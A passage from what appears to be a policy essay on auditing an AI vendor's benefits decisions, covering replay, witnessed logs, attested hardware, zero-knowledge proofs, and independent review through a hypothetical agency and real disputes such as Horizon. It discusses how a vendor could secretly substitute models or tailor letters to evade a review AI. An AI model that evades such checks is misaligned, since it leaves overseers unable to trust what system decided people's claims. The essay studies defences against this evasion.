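Replaying all 10,000 decisions would find all ten changed outcomes in the last row. This would mainly take machine time, so a vendor with a small, fast system has little reason to object. A replay cannot detect cases where the other model reached the same outcome. Those claimants lost nothing, but the vendor still broke its contract, and the agency's audit does not cover the model that decided their claims.

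Random variation weakens the check. Suppose rerunning the same language model changes 1% of outcomes. An honest vendor would then produce about five mismatches in 500 cases, so the agency might flag a vendor only at ten or more, a level an honest vendor would reach about 3% of the time. If another model decided 20% of cases, the agency should expect about ten mismatches, so it would catch the substitution only a little over half the time. The differences between honest providers suggest that the choice of machine matters too. The contract should therefore require the vendor to fix or record every random draw and to keep the hardware and software settings with each old version.

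### Logs with an outside witness

Replaying decisions is of little use if someone has rewritten the log. An append-only log lets the vendor add entries but makes any later change to them detectable. Each night, the vendor hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single string remains. That string also incorporates the previous night's, so a change to any earlier entry would alter every string that follows. The vendor sends each night's string to an outside witness, such as the national audit office, which stores it with the date.

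If a claimant disputes a decision a year later, the agency can check that the entry is the original. With about 330 decisions a day, the check requires the entry and about nine other strings, so the witness never needs to see anyone's personal data.

This method proves that nobody has altered or deleted an entry since the witness received the string, but not that the entry was true when the vendor wrote it. Witnessing would raise the invented agency's nightly logs from 1 to 2 in the evidence column of *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*.

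The computing cost is negligible, so most of the expense is in arranging for a witness and keeping its records safe. The technique is also mature, and web browsers rely on public logs of this kind, known as certificate transparency, to help catch wrongly issued website certificates. The agency could use a witness's string to detect that someone had destroyed part of a log, but not to restore the missing part, so it still has to keep its own copy.

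### Authentic records that are incomplete

A perfectly protected record may still cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* with figures from a company that provides verification services. The company's register held 3,413 public web addresses, which it had observed a total of 4,734 times. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of what was there. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it was set to read. The other eight were compressed files it had cut off at the same limit.

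When the software reads a truncated page, the hash is correct for the part it read but does not cover the rest. The company could sign the hash, have it witnessed and produce it on attested hardware, but these measures would not help because they protect against tampering, and nobody has tampered with anything.

Checking the length of a record does not solve the problem either. The company found 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations, and 294 of them had the same number of bytes as before. A check that compared only lengths would have missed 99% of the changes.

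Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a statement of scope to every important record. The statement shows whether the reading finished, which set of items the record came from, and what was left out and why. If a record has no such statement, an auditor may not use it to draw conclusions about anything beyond its contents.

In a benefits system, the missing part of the input could decide a claim. Suppose the vendor's software reads only the first ten pages of each upload, a claimant's payslip is on page 12, and the system refuses the claim. The log accurately records the ten pages the system received. Replaying those pages gives the same refusal, and the witness's string matches. The agency discovers the fault only by comparing the logged input with the full application in its own files.

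### Attested hardware

A witness cannot tell whether an entry was false from the start. Attestation addresses this with hardware-signed evidence of which program and model produced an output. The vendor loads the system into a protected area of a processor called a trusted execution environment. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded system, and the protected program produces a statement linking this fingerprint to the input and the decision. The statement's signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The agency checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against the one it published after the audit.

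A valid statement is good evidence that the audited system produced that decision from that input. It does not show that the input was true or that the system is accurate, and it covers only the software inside the protected area. If a separate program writes the refusal letter, the vendor has to protect that program too. The agency also needs a statement for every letter it sends, since a decision without one might not have come from the audited system.

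The agency also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe this as the drawback of an otherwise fast method. The other costs come mostly from moving the system to suitable machines and maintaining it there.

Some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), that using them for verification raises unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and that some chips may need replacing. They were considering governments determined to hide large AI projects from one another. A benefits vendor has far fewer resources and less to gain, so hardware that would not satisfy a treaty inspector may be adequate for checking decisions about housing support.

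### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights or requiring trust in a chip. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that later proofs can refer to. For each decision, the vendor rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations. It must then convince the agency that it knows values that satisfy every equation, and that the weights among them match the commitment.

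The sumcheck protocol spares the agency from checking the equations one by one. Much of a neural network's work is adding up products, and the protocol reduces a claim about a sum with 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a sum with about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the vendor has to answer a random challenge, and a vendor with a false total would almost certainly fail one of them. In practice, software can combine all the answers into one short proof. In the *NanoZK* (2026) design, the verifier also checks the commitment against the model's announced identity, which connects the proof to the system the agency audited.

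Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original calculation or more. Xia and colleagues explain that a proof has to account for every intermediate value and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. One system needs 803 seconds on a data-centre processor to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

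At that speed, proving one such reading for each of the invented agency's 10,000 claims would take about 2,230 hours, or 93 days on one processor. Proving 500 randomly chosen decisions would take less than five days. These estimates are low because real case files are longer and writing a letter requires further proofs. A simple formula like Kenya's would take far less computation to prove than a large language model.

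The computing time needed for proofs may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list one company's claim that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single processor. That would be about 20 times faster per token than the older system, with a model more than twice as large. The claim comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed. Some of the work also needs to be done only once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, notes that a developer can commit to a model's weights when it publishes the model and reuse that commitment in later audits.

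In the systems that Xia and colleagues measured, the proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed decimals. That version might decide borderline claims differently from the original, so the vendor would have to use the same version for real claimants. Neither a proof nor attestation shows that the inputs were true or that the model is fair. Proving that a model has a general property is harder than proving that it produced a particular output. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying model properties and making audits verifiable among the field's unsolved problems.

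Anchuri and colleagues offer an alternative that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The vendor commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation before it knows which ones the agency will inspect. The agency then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and checks each step against the audited weights. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, the method distinguished models whose behaviour differed greatly. It offers less protection against small changes, and it reveals some of the model's internal values to the agency. A public buyer that checks hundreds of decisions a month and can penalise a vendor for cheating may find this weaker guarantee sufficient.

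### The invented agency's arrangements

The hypothetical agency starts with the cheap measures. It publishes a fingerprint of every version, and the national audit office stores the nightly strings. Each log comes with a statement of scope. In most months the agency's engineers replay 500 decisions, but in one unannounced month each quarter they replay all 10,000. The agency plans to require attested hardware when it renews the contract. It does not ask for zero-knowledge proofs, because the replay gives it similar assurance about a deterministic system at much lower cost.

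In the first month, every fingerprint and string matches, and all 500 replayed decisions that have a log entry agree with their letters. But the agency has sent 10,000 letters, and the log has only 9,940 entries. The vendor traces the 60 missing entries to a backup server that took over during a two-hour failure. That server was running an older version of the rule, with last year's income limits, and nobody had connected it to the log. Caseworkers reread all 60 claims.

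## Showing outsiders that the state's check was fair

The hypothetical agency can now show that its results apply to the system claimants actually face. The vendor, a claimant or a journalist may still suspect the agency of arranging the answer it wanted, because it wrote the review AI's instructions, decided which flags to pursue and drafted the report. A state can also have strong reasons to prefer one answer.

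### The Post Office and Horizon

One such reason is that the state bought the system and has defended it in public. The British Post Office is state-owned, and self-employed subpostmasters run many of its branches. From about 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, software from Fujitsu. The software was faulty, but when it showed money missing, the Post Office often treated the shortfall as theft or false accounting. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025). Parliament quashed convictions by statute in May 2024.

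The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was robust. It needed one accounting system for thousands of branches, and admitting a serious fault would have cast doubt on convictions it had already won. It brought in a forensic firm, Second Sight, to investigate, but dismissed it in 2015 and closed the mediation scheme for subpostmasters. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts redress at about £1.73 billion, paid to over 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026.

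### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government may also want to punish a vendor. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic called this retaliation and sued in two courts, which considered different legal rules and reached different results.

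In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She saw no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law is concerned with the company's actions, not its motives (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

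The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a contractor honestly and openly enforcing its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The California ruling remains in effect. The appeal ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

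Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, also doubt the government's explanation, because it planned to phase Claude out over six months instead of at once. That inference is weak because, as they describe, Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have built Claude deeply into products that agencies use. Even a government that was sincerely worried would need time to remove it.

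Neither side's case rested on an AI audit. But if the Pentagon had used its own AI to review Claude that month and announced that Claude was unreliable, the truth of that finding would not have depended on whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic or had a genuine security concern. Outsiders would have needed a way to test the finding without first determining officials' motives.

### Rules on "unbiased" and American AI

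US purchasing rules give federal agencies another stake in the result of the check. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* explains that a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The stated aim is reasonable: a model should put accuracy first, acknowledge uncertainty and not be manipulated to favour a dogma. Agencies must put the requirement in their contracts and give staff a way to report outputs that break it. A vendor that fails to meet the requirement could lose the contract and face a claim for defrauding the government.

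Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult. A benefits decision has a right answer under the statute, but officials and vendors may disagree about which answer to a political question is neutral, and the government that sets the standard has political opponents.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models, and it defines responsible AI as free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Claude would fail the second requirement no matter how accurate it was. A military buyer understandably wants tools that work when it needs them, but a report that combined both requirements in one score would mislead readers about the model's accuracy.

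The state may also favour its own industry. Guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to use as much American-made AI as they can. The administration ties American leadership in AI to competitiveness and national security, and a domestic supplier may well be easier to inspect and sue. The law firm McCarter & English expects the preference to help American vendors in evaluations, though it is unclear how agencies will apply it. The guidance is evidence of a motive for bias, but it does not show that any agency has skewed a technical test. Outsiders may have the same doubt about US evaluations of Chinese models. An agency can reduce this doubt by scoring accuracy first and applying any national preference as a separate, visible step.

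### Public reviewers and private auditors

A public reviewer takes no fee from the vendor, can have the legal power to demand evidence, and answers to a legislature. These advantages protect the public only if the reviewer is independent of the officials who bought the system.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. It says that governments alone may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to check the most advanced AI, and that auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the market it proposes. The argument is also weaker for housing support than for the most advanced models, because the scarcest expertise in housing support is knowledge of the statute, which the agency's staff already have.

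Private auditors bring back the fee problem that Dudley found in US cloud security. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, so it doesn't seem to treat the problem as solved.

Dudley's account also shows how fragile public oversight can be. The small federal office that checks the security of cloud services was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. A state can bias its checks by leaving the reviewer too few staff to produce any findings.

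A third option is for the state to appoint and pay an auditor. Stein and colleagues note that such auditors have reason to do good work if they want to be appointed again, although many currently have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting. An appointed auditor may also learn which findings the ministry prefers. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can handle different stages. In US nuclear cybersecurity, for example, companies help collect the evidence, but public bodies judge it.

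The same division of work would suit the hypothetical agency. The agency holds the files, so it can run the review AI. The national audit office can approve the method beforehand and judge disputed findings.

### Publishing the instructions and error rates

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system used in an official action, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A dossier for the review AI would include its exact instructions, its model version, and its detection and false-flag rates. Anyone who read the instructions would notice if the agency had told the AI to treat every doubtful refusal as correct.

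Publishing the instructions and model version behind a result does not reveal other runs that the agency left out, even if the published details are accurate. Suppose the agency tries ten equally sensible sets of instructions, and the resulting estimates of the vendor's error rate scatter around 5.1% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If it publishes only the lowest estimate, the reported rate will average about 3.6%, and if it publishes only the highest, about 6.6%.

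The remedy is to file the instructions, the model version and the plan with the audit office before the run. The agency can still correct a mistake later, but it has to publish both results and explain the change.

Publishing the review AI's instructions also helps a vendor that wants to tailor its refusal letters to the review AI. The agency can delay publication until the month's decisions have gone out, but next month's instructions will probably be similar. The random sample that caseworkers decide from the statute is a better protection, because those caseworkers do not see the vendor's letters and cannot be influenced by them.

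*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends stating the conditions under which audit findings hold and treating the findings as expired when those conditions end. When the agency publishes an error rate, it should therefore name the version of the vendor's system that the rate covers, and mark the rate as out of date when the vendor releases a new version.

### Letting both sides re-run the check

The vendor and a claimants' representative can test whether the agency reported its results honestly by running the same model with the same instructions on the same files. This is easy if the agency uses an open-weight model, since anyone can obtain the weights.

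Running a different model tests whether the finding depends on the agency's choice of AI. The vendor can choose selectively, as the agency can, by trying several models and presenting the one that finds the fewest errors. Each side should therefore name its model in advance, and the audit office should measure that model's detection and false-flag rates on test files hidden from both sides. The office should also check whether the model comes from the same family as the vendor's system.

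Claimants' representatives need access to the files because the agency and the vendor may both be content to overlook wrong refusals. They also need money for computing and technical help. The agency cannot simply hand over 10,000 people's payslips, but each side's AI could read the files in a secure room at the audit office, on machines without an outside connection. This would solve most of the privacy problem, though it would be less convenient.

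If the parties' AIs disagree, a person still has to read the file, and even a unanimous vote among them should not decide anyone's claim.

### Replies, outside auditors and signatures

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. A written right of reply does this if the agency publishes the vendor's reply beside the finding and records a reason for every change it makes. The vendor needs the evidence behind the finding to reply effectively. Subpostmasters said that Horizon was wrong, but the Post Office controlled the records they needed to prove it. So the agency has to give the vendor the file, the flag and the caseworker's reasoning for each disputed decision.

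At about 500 wrong decisions a month, waiting 30 days for the vendor's reply before correcting anything would leave roughly another 500 households with wrong decisions. The agency should correct errors that caseworkers have confirmed without waiting for the reply.

An audit office outside the buying agency addresses the failure in the Second Sight case, where the body under investigation could dismiss the investigators. However, an office elsewhere in the executive may not be independent enough. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes the US Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. If the whole government wants a particular verdict, as it might in a dispute like the one with Anthropic, an auditor that answers to the legislature is safer. This reduces political pressure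 but doesn't end it, because legislative majorities can apply it too.

The last safeguard is a named official who signs the finding and can be questioned about it. Goodwin and Salem cite research that people tend to trust an AI's recommendation over human judgement even when they know it may be wrong, so an official who reads only the AI's summary adds little beyond a signature. Reviewing all 405 confirmed errors at five minutes each would take about 34 hours, so the official could instead read a random 40 in full and have each caseworker sign for the errors they confirmed.

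Naming the person who signed a finding also helps only if someone can make that person explain it. The Post Office's former general counsel, who lives in Australia, did not give oral evidence to the public inquiry into Horizon, and the inquiry's chair said he had no adequate means of compelling her. The duty to explain a finding should therefore fall on the signatory's office as well as the signatory, so that a successor has to explain it if the signatory has left.

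### Secret test files

Several of these remedies conflict with the need to keep test material secret. Outsiders cannot fully judge the claim that the review AI catches 80% of errors unless they see the 1,000 files behind it, which the agency has to keep from the vendor.

Delayed release eases the conflict. The agency can replace a quarter of the test set every three months and publish the retired files, so that every file becomes public within about a year. If two caseworkers each spend half an hour on every file, 250 new files take about 250 hours a quarter, plus time to plant faults and settle disagreements. The audit office holds a fingerprint of the whole set from the first day, so the agency cannot quietly swap out embarrassing files before release. The vendor will still learn from the retired files, so the new ones need new kinds of fault, not just new names.

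Many of the files come from real claimants and may never be fit to publish, because someone with an unusual household may be recognisable even with names removed. For these files, and for disputes that cannot wait a year, a court can appoint an expert who sees everything under a duty of confidentiality and reports on whether the answers and error rates are sound. The vendor can put questions to the expert without seeing the files. Both sides have to trust one person's judgement, so the court should choose someone whom neither side pays directly and who has not worked for either.

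### The presumption that computers work

A dispute may still end in court, where judges have to decide how much weight to give a machine's output. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it must prove that it worked. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a 1984 statute had required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repealing this requirement in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

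A subpostmaster had little chance of showing that Horizon was faulty without access to its records. PLC Magazine notes that the burden often falls on the party who knows least about the technology. The part that the legal presumption of computer reliability played in the convictions is less clear than many accounts suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Critics argue that it still effectively reversed the burden of proof. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It says that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, but might help defendants challenge the evidence against them.

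The ministry asked for views on reform in early 2025. It suggested limiting any change to evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting systems or automated fraud detection, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It is cautious because making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down a great many cases.

Reform has moved slowly since then. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing the presumption and requiring prosecutors to give a "reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable. A minister, Lord Stockwood, said that work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The presumption was still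 in place on 10 March, when the Lords discussed it again and Lord Beamish called the position an absurdity. As of October 2026, there was no sign that the presumption had been abolished or that the government had published a response to the 2025 consultation.

The presumption fits AI badly. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the consultation, considers both the 1984 rule and its replacement outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. For example, when the invented agency's review AI works exactly as designed, only 46% of its flags point to real errors. Evidence that the AI was working correctly would therefore do little to show that a particular flag is right.

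PLC Magazine notes that English civil law dropped its own requirement in 1995 and never replaced it with a presumption. The criminal rule would matter if the state used the vendor's output to prosecute a claimant for fraud, but it would not decide a contract dispute between the agency and the vendor.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Under Rule 702, expert testimony in American federal courts must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. A party might avoid these tests by offering an AI's conclusion without an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four tests to machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Output from simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt.

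The evidence committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a later letter in which the department argued that existing rules were enough and that the new one would damage litigation. Trial lawyers feared that it would cover routine evidence such as location data. Others objected that challenging an AI would require expensive experts, which would favour the richer party. Supporters replied that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

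*Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the committee delayed action in May 2026 while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and planned a symposium. In June, the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, treats the proposal as having failed. In his abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he argues that American rules already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable. He sees a gap for other witnesses, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. An agency official who told a court that "the AI found 880 errors" would exploit the same gap.

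The proposed tests are still a sensible standard for an agency to meet voluntarily. They would also make it harder to keep a tool's details secret, because a hearing would probably require error rates, training data and validation studies. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that sellers of forensic tools are reluctant to disclose these. An agency that runs an open-weight model and measures its own error rates can supply much of this information itself, though it may not know what the developer trained the model on.

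*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that American courts adopt "deference to audit". Judges would check that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. A careful agency would gain the court's deference, but so would one that could arrange a lenient audit of its own system.

### The invented vendor disputes the finding

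The hypothetical agency tells its vendor that caseworkers have confirmed 405 wrong decisions among the month's 880 flags. The contract allows 200. The vendor accepts 180 and disputes 225, saying its own AI found most of the disputed decisions correct. The audit office gives the AI's results little weight after discovering that it belongs to the same model family as the decision system.

In 135 of the disputed cases, the parties disagree about the facts. The audit office appoints an expert, who rereads a random 60 without knowing what either side or any AI concluded, and finds 42 of the decisions wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong decisions is about 57% to 80%, or roughly 78 to 108 of the 135. Using the low end and adding the 180 errors that the vendor accepts gives at least 258 wrong decisions, so the vendor has broken the limit. Caseworkers from another office reread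 the remaining 75 because those households' claims still have to be settled.

The other 90 cases involve people who started a job late in the month, for whom the vendor's system counted a full month's salary. The vendor's written reply includes an email in which the agency's purchasing team told it to use the salary stated in the employer's letter. The team sent the email after the outside lawyer had approved the specification. The vendor therefore owes no penalty for these 90 cases, but the decisions still appear wrong under the statute, and the agency is responsible for them.

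The purchasing team asks to keep the email out of the report on the grounds that it is internal correspondence. The audit office publishes the email with the vendor's reply, and a named deputy auditor signs the finding. The claimants' representative uses its own AI to reread the decisions that the state's model passed, and reports 60 more possible errors. Caseworkers confirm 22, all wrong refusals.

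The agency withholds part of the fee, and the vendor sues. In court, the agency relies on the statute, the files and the people who reread them, and mentions the review AI only to explain how it found the cases. The judge therefore doesn't need to decide whether the AI is reliable. If the agency also wanted to claim for all of the estimated 507 or so wrong decisions, including errors nobody has identified, it would need an expert to defend the AI's measured error rates.
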